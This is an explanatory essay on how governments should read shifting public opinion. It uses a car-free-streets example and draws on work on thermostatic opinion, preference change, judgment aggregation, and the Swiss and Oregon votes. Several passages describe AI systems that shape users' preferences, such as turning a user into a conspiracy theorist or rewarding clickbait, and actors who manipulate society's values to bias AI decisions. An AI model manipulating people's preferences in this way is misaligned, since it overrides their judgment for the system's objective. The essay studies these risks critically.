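Software that takes "more" as a fixed instruction will therefore overshoot. Suppose last year's answers showed that residents wanted more car-free streets, and the software adds four at a time. The town goes from four to eight, then to twelve and sixteen, by which time residents want six streets reopened to cars. Asking again before each step would help but not solve the problem. At eight streets most people would say "more", at twelve they would say "fewer", and the software would move back and forth between the two without reaching ten. It needs to take smaller steps as it approaches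 the target, or ask residents how many streets they want.

Wlezien found that the public's demand for spending fell when spending rose, and vice versa. *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, used his model to offer another explanation for a rightward shift in American opinion that others had blamed on the weak economy. It suggested that people may have wanted less government because they had just been given more.

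The public knows very little about politics, so it may seem odd that it responds to policy at all. Stuart Soroka, who developed the model further with Wlezien, calls this a mystery in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*. One possible explanation is that random answers cancel out. Suppose only a fifth of a town's residents notice how many streets are closed, and everyone else answers at random. If the share of attentive residents who want more closed falls from 70 to 40 percent after a round of closures, the share in the whole town falls from 54 to 48 percent. The total moves in the right direction, but by much less than attentive opinion does. The change comes entirely from the attentive fifth, though, and Althaus's work suggests that such people may be richer than their neighbours and want different things.

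### Where the thermostat fails

In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue that the model fits only issues that divide the parties, which cover most of the questions pollsters ask. Opinion follows another pattern on issues where the parties do not differ, and on issues of cultural change it moves in one direction for a long time as a society's values shift. A government that expected demand to fall after each reform would misread these cultural issues. The town could make the same mistake if residents discovered that they liked quiet streets. Their preferred number might rise from ten to fourteen as the closures went ahead, so they would keep asking for more even as the town met their demands.

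People may also react to politicians rather than to policy. Good Authority's *On trade, public opinion is already moving away from Trump* (2025) reports that Americans became more favourable to trade while President Trump was calling it a threat to the economy, and calls this a thermostatic response. But the Gallup poll it cites dates from early February 2025, about two months before Trump announced his broadest tariffs. Most of the policy had not yet taken effect, so people were probably responding at least partly to what he said or to their opinion of him.

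A recent dispute concerns support for democracy itself. In 2020, Christopher Claassen argued that people value democracy more when it is under threat and turn against it when it expands. An older theory says instead that living in a democracy gradually makes people support it. Claassen combined answers to more than 60 different survey questions into a single measure of support for each country and year. *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change* (Hu, Tai and Solt, 2025) showed that his conclusions depended on subtle decisions about how to code those answers, and that other decisions would have been just as reasonable. This criticism does not affect Wlezien's findings on spending, because the government's budget is a much clearer measure of policy.

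The town could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking "How many streets should be car-free?", because a resident who wants ten can give the same answer before and after the closures. The town could then adopt the median answer, the one with as many residents above it as below. A number is harder to give than a yes or a no, though, and people's answers to harder questions vary more. If those errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, they should have little effect on the median in a town of 10,000. But the median will be too low if most residents guess too low because they have forgotten which streets are already closed.

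## Which changes of mind should a government follow?

A bigger poll gives the town a more accurate total, but the town still has to decide which of a person's views to count. Take Ruth, a resident who is sincere each time she gives her view. In January she opposes the traffic ban. The town introduces it anyway, and by June she supports it, because she has come to enjoy walking to the market along a quiet street. One evening in November she sits for an hour in a queue of diverted cars, and when the daily question arrives she answers no.

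The philosopher Richard Pettigrew notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that people's values can change gradually or abruptly, briefly or permanently, and from external or internal causes. Ruth's June change was gradual and lasted months. The town's own ban induced it, though nobody deceived her. Her November change was sudden and may be gone by the weekend.

### The latest answer or the lasting one

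If the town follows Ruth's latest answer, nobody has to judge her reasons, and she decides because she lives under the rule now. But the rule will also cover days when she feels differently, and people often let how they feel at the moment decide a question about later. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Similarly, in November Ruth may be letting a single evening's traffic affect her view of the whole winter.

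People sometimes expect to change their minds and ask others in advance to ignore the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, telling her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order a burger. Ordering the burger would break an instruction she gave for exactly this situation, but refusing would overrule the present Alice, who is the only one the assistant can help.

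The town could instead follow whichever view lasts. It would then ignore Ruth's November answer unless she repeated it for some weeks. This works well for bad moods, but it delays the response to lasting changes, which at first look just like noise, as the kidney studies found. Ruth's November answer may also reflect something she has learned since June, such as that the diversion adds an hour to her journey every time it rains.

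A harder problem is that Ruth held both views for a long time. She opposed the ban for as long as she had thought about it, then supported it for months. By June she had experienced the quiet street, which she could only imagine in January. That experience is a good reason to prefer her later view, but the reason doesn't depend on how long she held either view.

### What Ruth would want if she knew more

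An idealised preference is what a person would want if informed, calm and reflective. In a well-known version from 1977, the economist John Harsanyi proposed basing moral decisions on the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state to choose. He excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on malice or envy. In 1986 the political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" and argued that the reasons for respecting what people want can also be reasons for setting some of their wants aside.

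The idea is most convincing when someone has a fact wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Likewise, if Ruth opposes the ban only because she wrongly thinks it delays ambulances, then in a clear sense she doesn't want the road reopened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a goal for an AI far more intelligent than people. The AI would work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of people might win over a weak and confused one held by 60 percent.

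Yudkowsky also described three ways in which the exercise can go badly:

- Spread is unpredictability. Nobody can say what Ruth would conclude after a year's reflection, because it depends on chance.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Ruth might resent the ban whenever it is in force and miss it whenever it is gone.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

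The more there is of any of these, the less the AI should do in people's name. They should also weaken its case for positive action faster than its case for preventing something. If too much is unclear, the AI should stop and leave the question open.

He thought people should be far more cautious than such an AI when they claim to know what someone else really wants. We are bad at predicting what others would conclude, and too ready to interfere for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's deeper wishes. By that standard, the town may tell Ruth the ambulance times and ask her again. If she still says no, the town may have other grounds for keeping the ban, but it can't claim that she secretly wants it.

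Long extrapolations raise a further difficulty because they might replace a person's aims. A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who cares about how a mathematical game turns out. Education could turn the hunter into the scientist, but the scientist's aims are hardly the hunter's aims with better information. Similarly, twenty years of imagined study might give Ruth different aims, whereas correcting her belief about ambulances would not.

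### Is there a rational self underneath?

Economists who study people's mistakes often try to recover the preferences behind them, a project known as preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser inside an ordinary human mind. This agent's preferences are supposed to appear once hunger, haste and suggestibility are removed. They see no psychological reason to believe that such an agent exists.

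One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had to choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug and could sell it back wanted $7.12. Both groups faced the same options, a mug or some cash to take home, so the difference looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

They illustrate this with SuperReasoner, an imaginary man who has unlimited information, intelligence and self-control but otherwise shares the feelings of an ordinary man named Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows how the cake would affect his arteries and how much he would enjoy it. He may still find no fact that makes either choice better overall. If so, he can take whichever is at the front without breaking any principle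 of reasoning, and his choices would then depend on the display just as Joe's do.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity, for example, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. Ruth's belief about ambulances is a mistake of this type. Her feelings about a quiet street and a slow drive are more like the choice between cake and fruit. Even if she knew every fact, she might still favour the ban when the question mentions children and oppose it when the question mentions getting to work.

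Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification against its critics by arguing that it needs only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not an inner agent who reasons perfectly. People sometimes hold themselves to this standard of consistency. The statistician Leonard Savage once noticed that his choices between some hypothetical gambles violated his own theory of rational choice. He laid the gambles out differently and reconsidered, though he still found his first answers attractive.

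This preserves the idea that a preference can be corrected, but a government also needs a way to decide what the correction should be. If Ruth is to be consistent, her answers to two wordings of one question should match, but either answer could be changed to achieve that. Savage made that choice for himself. If an official makes it for Ruth, the official's values can affect the result without anyone noticing.

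Even a modest correction can overrule what a person values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and whom the government would like to steer towards £200. She may care much less about her life at 70 than about her life now. Experts disagree about whether this is a flaw that calm reflection would remove or simply what she values. The government is helping her in the first case and overruling her in the second. Similarly, if Ruth cares more about this winter's commute than about the town's air in twenty years, an official who walks to work may find it easy to call her short-sighted.

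Sometimes there is no alternative to guessing what a person wants. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctors would estimate the usual biases and remove them mathematically. The town doesn't need to guess, because Ruth can speak for herself. It should give her the figures and a few days to think, then count what she says.

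### Past, present and future selves

More facts won't help if the decision will change what a person values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such events personally transformative experiences, and the standard example is having a child. They complicate a popular test of when a government may "nudge" people, or steer them by how it presents their options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein and Paul later pointed out that this test doesn't work properly when the nudge changes the values people use to judge.

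Pettigrew imagines that he is child-free and content, and slightly prefers to stay that way. The government nudges him into adopting a child. He bonds with the child, his values change, and he is delighted that the government interfered. The nudge passes the test, although it pushed him towards something he didn't want, and he approves only because it worked. Ruth's approval in June has the same weakness, so the council can't prove that it was right to impose the ban merely by pointing to people who got used to it.

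Asking people both before and after would rule out that nudge but still allow another bad one. Suppose someone without children values being a parent at 128 and being child-free at 120. After adopting, they value parenthood at only 12 and child-free life at 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, yet adopting has taken them from a life they valued at 120 to one they now value at 12.

Pettigrew therefore wants people to choose on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future. He compares a person to a collective whose members have different values, so the problem resembles that of a state with many citizens. Each self scores each possible life, and the person deciding gives each self a weight:

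value of an outcome = sum of (weight of each self × that self's score for the outcome)

Because the selves give scores and not just rankings, Arrow's theorem does not rule this out.

Suppose the present self counts three times as much as the future one. In the unhappy case, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying child-free scores 120, since those values would not change, so the nudge is illegitimate. In the happy case, the contented man values being child-free at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 if he became a parent. Parenthood therefore scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and staying child-free scores 12. Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge him to adopt, provided that his weighted values favour it both before and after.

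Many people will find that hard to accept, especially since the future self needs so little weight. If its weight is w, parenthood scores 8 + 120w, which exceeds 12 once w is above one thirtieth. Even a 4 percent weight is enough, because the future self's preference is so strong. A government that could turn people into enthusiasts could easily pass this test. People have some protection, since they may give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent and little to one they hardly recognise, but they would have to set those weights before they became enthusiasts.

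Ruth's case shows how much depends on the weights. Say she scores the open road and the ban out of ten, and leave her future selves aside:

| Ruth's view | Open road | Ban | How long she held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7 | 4 | 22 weeks |
| June | 4 | 8 | 22 weeks |
| November | 9 | 2 | 1 week |

If each week counts equally, the ban wins by 5.9 to 5.6. If Ruth's current preferences get half the weight and the earlier weeks share the rest, the open road wins by 7.3 to 4.0. Equal weighting is useful because a bad mood counts only in proportion to how long it lasted, but Ruth doesn't have to count that way.

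Pettigrew suggests that governments could estimate people's weights from what they say and how they have chosen before, though he admits that many people have never set any. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who revises the weights at every decision may end up with plans that contradict one another, and they report that the scheme did not convince Paul. Pettigrew's scheme is a good way for Ruth to think about her own choice, but a council using it for 10,000 residents would need weights that mostly don't exist.

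### Wanting less because less is available

A view can last for decades and still be a poor guide. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. Ruth may have come to love the quiet street, or she may have given up on driving through the centre and told herself that she never liked it. She would give the same answers in June in either case.

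The economist Amartya Sen saw a more serious version of this problem among people living in lasting deprivation, who often come to accept it. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which nearly half of the widowers, but hardly any of the widows, said their health was poor or indifferent, even though widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Indian women who had not thought of their malnutrition or dirty water as something to protest about until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Their earlier answers would have been consistent and easy for a preference model to predict, and a policy based on that model would have done very little for them.

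So the steadiness that long panel surveys find in many opinions doesn't by itself give those opinions authority. But it would be just as wrong to dismiss every want that has adapted to circumstances. Someone who takes up wheelchair basketball after losing the use of their legs has adjusted to what is possible, and it would be very arrogant for an official to discount their enthusiasm for it. Elster offered a partial check: if people are free to have the alternative and still don't want it, necessity hasn't shaped their preference. The town could apply this check by reopening the road for a month and then asking Ruth again.

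That is easy for a road and impossible for a childhood without schooling. Nussbaum judged such cases by a list of things every person should be able to do and be, so she gave up preferences as the final standard. In the programme she described, the government itself changed what people wanted. Few would call that manipulation, but the reason it isn't needs some explanation.

### When a system helps to make the preference

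This problem is sharper for software, because its designers have to specify in advance whose evaluation it should maximise. Carroll and colleagues use a model with a separate reward function for each state of mind. In that model, a situation is ambiguous if no single plan is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

They work through the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores each nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge energises her, and energised Diana scores each nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, the totals are:

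| Who judges | Always nudge | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | −300 | +30 |
| Energised Diana | +300 | −300 |
| Diana as she is at each step | +100 | +30 |

If the system goes by how Diana feels at each step, it will nudge her off the sofa, and many people would be glad. But Bob's scores are exactly the same, and the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Any formula that uses only the scores must treat the two alike, so it will influence either both of them or neither.

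Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found none that works in every situation. Another of their cases, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why some of these objectives fail. In the case, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

| What the system maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | It pays to convert Bob |
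| Everything judged by the person's final preferences | It pays to convert Bob even sooner, since his earlier objections never count |
| Everything judged by the person's initial preferences | The system can entrench a bad starting view, or push Derek into a life he will hate |
| Everything judged by the preferences the person would have developed without the system | Derek still ends up a poet, and the system can't help anyone develop better preferences |
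| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| Everything judged by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| The best plan that no reachable state of mind rates below doing nothing | Often no plan qualifies except doing nothing |

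Most of the answers about Ruth resemble one of these objectives. Following her latest answer is like the first, judging by her later approval is like the second, and idealising her preferences is like the seventh. The researchers devised the eighth themselves, and it is the most careful. It protects Bob completely, but it also forbids every nudge to Diana, because Diana would object when tired.

Doing nothing is a more problematic baseline for measuring a government's influence than an app's. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had not acted, though they admit that this can be hard to define. If the council leaves the road open, residents buy second cars, stop cycling and come to depend on driving through the centre. Leaving the road open therefore shapes their preferences, just as a ban would. A rule against influencing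 people would in practice favour whatever the council was already doing.

Exercise makes Diana feel as she would expect it to, while Bob comes to believe things that are false, and the numbers don't capture this difference. The town can ask similar questions about Ruth's change of mind in June. The council announced the ban openly, she judged the street by walking down it, and she could still change her mind in November. Her new view deserves considerable weight, though people who opposed the ban in January may fairly complain that nobody asked them first. If the software had changed her mind by sending her a photograph of children playing just before each day's question, her approval would deserve much less weight. Carroll and colleagues point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of which changes of mind should count, and hope that AI systems might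 too.

### Changing the voters' values

People who can't win a vote can try to change what the voters want. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines this danger for AI systems that act on the combined values of a society. The outcome depends on whose values count, how the system measures them and how it combines them, and people can interfere at each point. For example, they can ask loaded questions or draw electoral districts to suit themselves. They can also change the population itself, through propaganda, forced assimilation or, at the extreme, killing those who disagree.

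If a government forces a minority to abandon its traditions, even a fair and perfectly accurate survey of everyone afterwards will reflect what the government did. Baum argues that the genocide of Indigenous peoples has already biased any such survey, because many more people would otherwise hold their values. In an extreme case, a country that knew a powerful AI would follow the values of everyone alive might see a reason to attack its rivals first.

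Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts a society's combined values in a direction the actor prefers. This includes many things most people welcome, such as teaching ethics. Suppose a haulage firm spreads a false story that a patient died because of the traffic ban, while a doctor gives public talks on how exhaust fumes affect children's lungs. If each changes 300 votes, the software records two equal changes of opinion, and the totals don't show that one is worse.

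The town therefore needs a separate standard for acceptable influence. Baum argues that it can't derive this standard from the residents' combined values, because the standard helps to determine what those values will be. This is a strong argument against software that derives everything from a poll. But it also revives the worry about idealising, since whoever writes the standard may include their own opinions. The town can reduce that risk by settling the standard before anyone knows which side it will help. Supporters and opponents of the ban could agree in advance to forbid making up deaths, and to hold the council's software to the same rule as the haulage firm.

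## Why do wants not translate directly into rules?

Suppose the town has agreed what counts as fair persuasion, polled its residents carefully, and found a large, steady majority who think the centre should be quieter. Drivers can't obey that opinion, and traffic wardens can't enforce it, until somebody turns it into a rule. That takes a series of decisions that most residents have never considered. If the result disappoints them, they may seem to have changed their minds even though they still want the same thing.

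### From "the centre should be quieter" to a traffic rule

| Step | What the council has to decide | What the stated preference settles |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Whether to ban traffic, slow it down or resurface the road | Only that the measure should reduce noise |
| Scope | Which streets, hours and vehicles to cover | That the noisy central streets matter most |
| Exceptions | Whether to let in ambulances, buses, deliveries and disabled drivers | Only that there can't be too many |
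| Costs | How much delay to accept, and who should bear it | Nothing |
| Enforcement | Whether to use wardens, cameras or bollards, and how large to make the fine | Nothing |
| Existing law | Whether the council has the power to close the road at all | Nothing |

How to give people what they want depends partly on facts that no poll can supply. Halving the number of vehicles lowers traffic noise by only about 3 decibels if nothing else changes, and people barely notice the difference. To make the street sound half as loud, the council would have to remove about nine vehicles in ten. A resident who supports a modest cut in traffic because she wants a much quieter street won't get one that way.

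Popular exceptions can undo a popular rule. Of every 100 vehicles that drive through the centre, say 25 belong to people who live there, 20 are making deliveries, 15 belong to tradespeople and 10 are taxis. A majority might support an exception for each group, but together the exceptions would let 70 of the 100 vehicles back in. The noise would then be only about 1.5 decibels lower than before the ban, so the centre would sound much the same.

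The council also has to weigh quiet against drivers' time. If the diversion delays 3,000 drivers a day by six minutes each, they lose 300 hours a day in total. A poll about noise doesn't show how many hours a quieter street is worth, or whether people living along the diversion should put up with the extra traffic. Residents may also object to how the rule is enforced, and one who hates the noise may hate cameras that record her movements even more.

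National governments often leave such decisions to officials. The US Clean Air Act sets broad goals, such as less pollution and better public health, and the Environmental Protection Agency decides how much economic cost to accept in pursuing them. Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026), in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, point out that these trade-offs always involve balancing values, and that regulators usually do this out of public view. In their example, a city must decide where to put several polluting power plants. A simple majority vote could put them all in one neighbourhood, because everyone who lives elsewhere would prefer that. Giving more weight to the people who would suffer most might spread the plants out.

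One proposal is for software in which separate AI agents model the preferences of each affected group. An openly chosen rule would combine these preferences into a recommendation, and a human regulator would decide. Nobody has built such a system for regulation. It could show people which values lay behind a decision, but someone would still have to choose those values.

### Complaints and remedies

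Perhaps the town should ask residents only how the street affects them, since that is what they know best. People discussed this idea on the forum LessWrong in response to the post *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*. The post proposed that citizens write their concerns in their own words and that a language model merge them into a statement of collective views, which could guide legislation.

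One commenter objected that people can report fairly reliably whether they are happy or hungry but often suggest terrible remedies. Someone with a legitimate complaint about access to healthcare might want the government to fund homeopathy. The post's author agreed and suggested that the system separate complaints such as "My cost of living is too high" from proposals such as "Taxes need to go down because my cost of living is too high".

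A resident who says that lorries keep her awake is giving good evidence about her street, but if she proposes banning them, she is guessing at what would help. Complaints may also change less than the remedies people propose. If she asks for a ban in January, a lower speed limit in March and a new road surface in June, her preferences might look unstable in software that records only her proposals, even though her complaint has stayed the same.

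But the line between complaint and remedy isn't always clear. Someone who opposes cameras may accept that they would work but object to the surveillance, and "taxes need to go down" may express a view about fairness. If the software discards such statements as amateur policy advice, it also discards the preferences they express. Complaints can also mislead a government about causes because, as the commenter noted, today's economic troubles may result from what the previous government did. The more the town relies on complaints alone, the more power it gives to whoever chooses the remedies.

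Another approach is to collect much more detail. *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, a 2023 essay by Schneier that credits the idea jointly to the AI researcher Tantum Collins, compares a ballot to a restaurant menu. Both lose information by making people with complicated wants pick from a few standard options. AI might be able to preserve that detail. A resident could explain that she would support the ban if she could still drive to the chemist on Tuesdays, which would help the council write its exceptions. But many residents will have no view on bollards, however much space the town gives them to express one. And even if everyone had complete and consistent views, the town might not be able to combine them into a single set.

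### When consistent people make an inconsistent town

Suppose the council puts three statements to the residents, who divide into three equal groups:

| | Ban cars | If we ban cars, we must build a car park | Build the car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Last third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's views make sense. People in the second third think that drivers could take the bus, so a ban wouldn't require a car park. The last third think it would, and they want neither a ban nor a car park. Yet the town has voted to ban cars, agreed that a ban requires a car park, and refused to build one, a combination of views that no resident holds.

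This is an example of what List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the discursive dilemma. They proved a general result for groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims along with a claim that combines them. No procedure can do all of the following:

- It accepts any combination of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
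- It treats all people alike.
- It treats all claims alike, so that the group's verdict on each claim depends only on what people think of that claim, and in the same way every time.
- It always gives the group views that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, whereas this result is about yes-or-no judgments that bear on one another. Neither depends on anyone changing their mind.

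A town can escape by giving up one of the requirements. It could stop treating all claims alike, for example by voting only on the first two statements and accepting whatever they imply, but it would then build a car park that two thirds of residents oppose. Voting this way can even commit a group to something every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two out of three accept each reason, so a vote on the reasons would commit them to it.

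The town could instead let the mayor resolve any contradiction, but that gives one person more say than the rest. Or it could require a larger majority. List and Pettit show that when there are three statements, accepting only verdicts with more than two-thirds support prevents contradictions. Fewer than a third of people reject each accepted verdict, so at least one person accepts them all. That person's views are consistent, so the accepted verdicts are too. In the town, however, every verdict has exactly two-thirds support, so the town would decide nothing under this rule.

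Discussion sometimes helps by leading people to arrange their views along a single scale, and majority voting can then give consistent results. But nobody can guarantee that discussion will have this effect.

People can easily mistake the dilemma for instability when the votes take place at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. If the town voted on its three statements months apart, a newspaper might report in the autumn that residents had turned against the ban they chose in spring.

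### Packages that nobody chose

Separate votes can also produce an unpopular package when the measures don't contradict one another. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, show that the winning combination of results can be the one the fewest people voted for. Suppose a third of the town votes for the traffic ban and free buses but against a tax freeze, another third votes for the ban and the freeze but against free buses, and the rest vote for free buses and the freeze but against the ban. All three measures pass with two-thirds support, though nobody voted for all three.

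In 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions at once. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found that none matched the county's results on all 28, which is less surprising given the 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. The results on three propositions about borrowing money for the environment are more revealing. The county approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6 percent of voters had chosen. Far more had voted for all three (26 percent) or against all three (25 percent).

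### What people need from a rule

Even a coherent decision can make a bad rule. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller told the story of a king named Rex who tried to reform his country's law and failed in eight ways, and he drew a condition for law from each failure. Rules should be general, public, prospective (applying to future conduct), clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably constant over time, and officials should apply them as written. Fuller thought a country that completely failed to meet any one of these conditions would have no legal system.

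"Keep the centre quiet" is too vague to be a rule, because a driver can't tell whether her car is too loud. A clear rule would be one such as "No motor vehicles on Market Street between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m." Some residents might be unable to obey a ban that relied on a car park the council had refused to build. And if the evening's poll decided whether that morning's journeys had been legal, drivers couldn't have known the rule in time.

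Fuller saw a close connection between changing the law too often and applying it retrospectively. In both cases, people act on one rule and are then subject to another. For example, a baker might sell her van and buy a cargo bike because of the ban. If the road reopens a month later, her decision becomes an expensive mistake, even though nobody has punished her.

Frequent changes can therefore do harm even when a majority wants each one. Suppose each of 10,000 residents gains £1 a day from living under the rule they prefer, and the majority flips every 30 days, always by 5,200 to 4,800. The majority's preferred rule is then worth £400 a day more than the alternative. If each switch costs £20,000 in new signs, delivery contracts and rearranged routines, it takes 50 days to recover that cost, but the majority flips back after 30. Over two months, following the majority would bring £12,000 more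 benefit than keeping the original rule, but the two switches would cost £40,000.

The daily question doesn't reveal this, because people are asked which rule they prefer, not whether the difference is worth the disruption of changing. Reversals also make later rules less effective. After two of them, the baker will keep her van whatever the council announces, and a bus company may refuse to buy new buses. Even if the third ban is permanent, people won't adapt to it until they believe it will last.

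Software could make this problem worse by making changes cheap for the government. Hofweber and colleagues want their system to alert regulators when new facts or values undermine an old decision, and to recommend a new one at little cost. That would be useful if scientists discovered that a chemical was more dangerous than they had thought. But a factory that had just installed equipment to meet the old standard would have to pay to replace it. The regulator could take such costs into account because it makes the final decision. The next section covers ways to slow change down.

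### Switzerland's vote on immigration

On 9 February 2014, Swiss voters approved a proposal called "Against mass immigration". The Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 9. Februar 2014* (2014) gives the official result as 1,463,854 votes to 1,444,552, on a turnout of 56.57 percent. The proposal would have failed if 9,652 supporters, about a third of one percent of those who cast valid votes, had voted against it.

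Voters had approved something more specific than "less immigration". As Maiani and Boillet (2017) explain in *EU-Swiss free movement and “stop mass immigration”*, the new constitutional article required quotas and a preference for Swiss workers, prohibited new treaties that conflicted with either, and gave the government three years to renegotiate existing ones. But it didn't set the size of the quotas, or say what should happen if the European Union refused to renegotiate its free movement agreement with Switzerland. The EU did refuse, and ending that agreement would also have ended six others linked to it.

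People who vote "yes" on the same proposal can want different things. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 9. Februar 2014* (Sciarini, Nai and Tresch, 2014) reports a survey taken after the vote that asked supporters for their main reason. Thirty-four percent said that there were too many foreigners or that they opposed immigration, 17 percent wanted Switzerland to limit or control it, and 11 percent wanted to protest or send a signal. A government could satisfy voters who want control without satisfying those who want fewer foreigners, and protest voters may not need any particular law.

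Supporters' views on the EU treaties were harder still to turn into a rule. Eighty-two percent agreed that Switzerland should risk losing the treaties if controlling immigration required it. However, 56 percent rejected the claim that controlling immigration would breach the free-movement agreement and end the treaties. At least 38 percent must have held both views, so many supporters were willing to risk the treaties but didn't expect to lose them.

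The government's first draft law, described in the Swiss Federal Council's *Controlling immigration*, included annual quotas. In December 2016, parliament passed a law without them. VISCHER's *Implementation of the mass immigration initiative* (2016), a note by a Swiss law firm, reports that the lower house approved the law by 98 votes to 67, with 33 abstentions, and that the law preserved free movement but contradicted the wording of the constitution. One member of parliament, quoted by Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, compared the proposal to an architect's plan that would make the house fall down. The main result was a much milder rule, described in arbeit.swiss' *Job registration requirement*. Since July 2018, employers have had to register vacancies in occupations with high unemployment, to give people already in Switzerland a better chance of filling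 them.

Critics said that parliament had ignored the will of the people, and they had a strong case on quotas, which the article plainly required. But voters had also supported extending free movement in 2005 and 2009. Together, these votes resembled the town's decision to ban cars without building a car park, and parliament couldn't honour all of them.

In September 2020, Swiss voters rejected another proposal, this one explicitly to end free movement with the EU, by 61.7 percent to 38.3. The result doesn't show how many people had changed their preference since 2014, because the two votes were on different questions. In the 2014 survey, 63 percent of voters had accepted the risk of losing the treaties, but accepting that risk is different from voting to end a treaty. Sciarini and colleagues also suspected that some opponents of the 2014 proposal had agreed with the survey statement only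 because they thought the risk was real.

The same difficulty arose in June 2026, when Swiss voters rejected a proposal to cap the population at ten million. Lavanchy (2026), in *Analysis of the Swiss vote against capping the population at 10 million*, reports that 54.8 percent voted against it and notes that the cap could ultimately have required Switzerland to end its free-movement agreement. Rigendinger (2026), in *Swiss say 'no' to population cap but want solutions-driven debate on migration*, reports a political analyst's view that concern about immigration remains widespread. Most likely, many Swiss voters have wanted less immigration for years, but not enough to give up free movement. Some people surely did change their minds, but the results could have occurred even if few did.

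### Oregon's drug law

Oregon's voters approved a far more complete rule in November 2020. Measure 110 replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs such as heroin with a $100 fine, which people could avoid by calling a hotline for a health screening. The measure also directed cannabis tax revenue to addiction services. It passed with 58.5 percent of the vote, 1,333,268 to 947,313.

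The new penalties took effect in February 2021, but most of the first large round of treatment money didn't reach providers until 2022. Few people who received a ticket called the hotline, and those who ignored the ticket faced no further penalty. Supporters had wanted drug users to get treatment instead of punishment, but the tickets gave users little reason to seek treatment. Meanwhile, the powerful opioid fentanyl spread through the state and overdose deaths rose. Researchers disagree about whether Measure 110 contributed to the deaths, because its effects are hard to separate from those of fentanyl.

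In August 2023, an Emerson College poll found that 56 percent of Oregon voters favoured repealing the whole measure and 64 percent favoured repealing parts of it. In 2024, the state legislature made possession a crime again with House Bill 4002, which passed 51 to 7 in the House and 21 to 8 in the Senate. Counties could choose to offer people treatment instead of prosecution. The law kept the funding for addiction services and gave about five months' notice before the new penalties began in September. These steps limited the harm to clinics that had hired staff and to people who had relied on the old rule.

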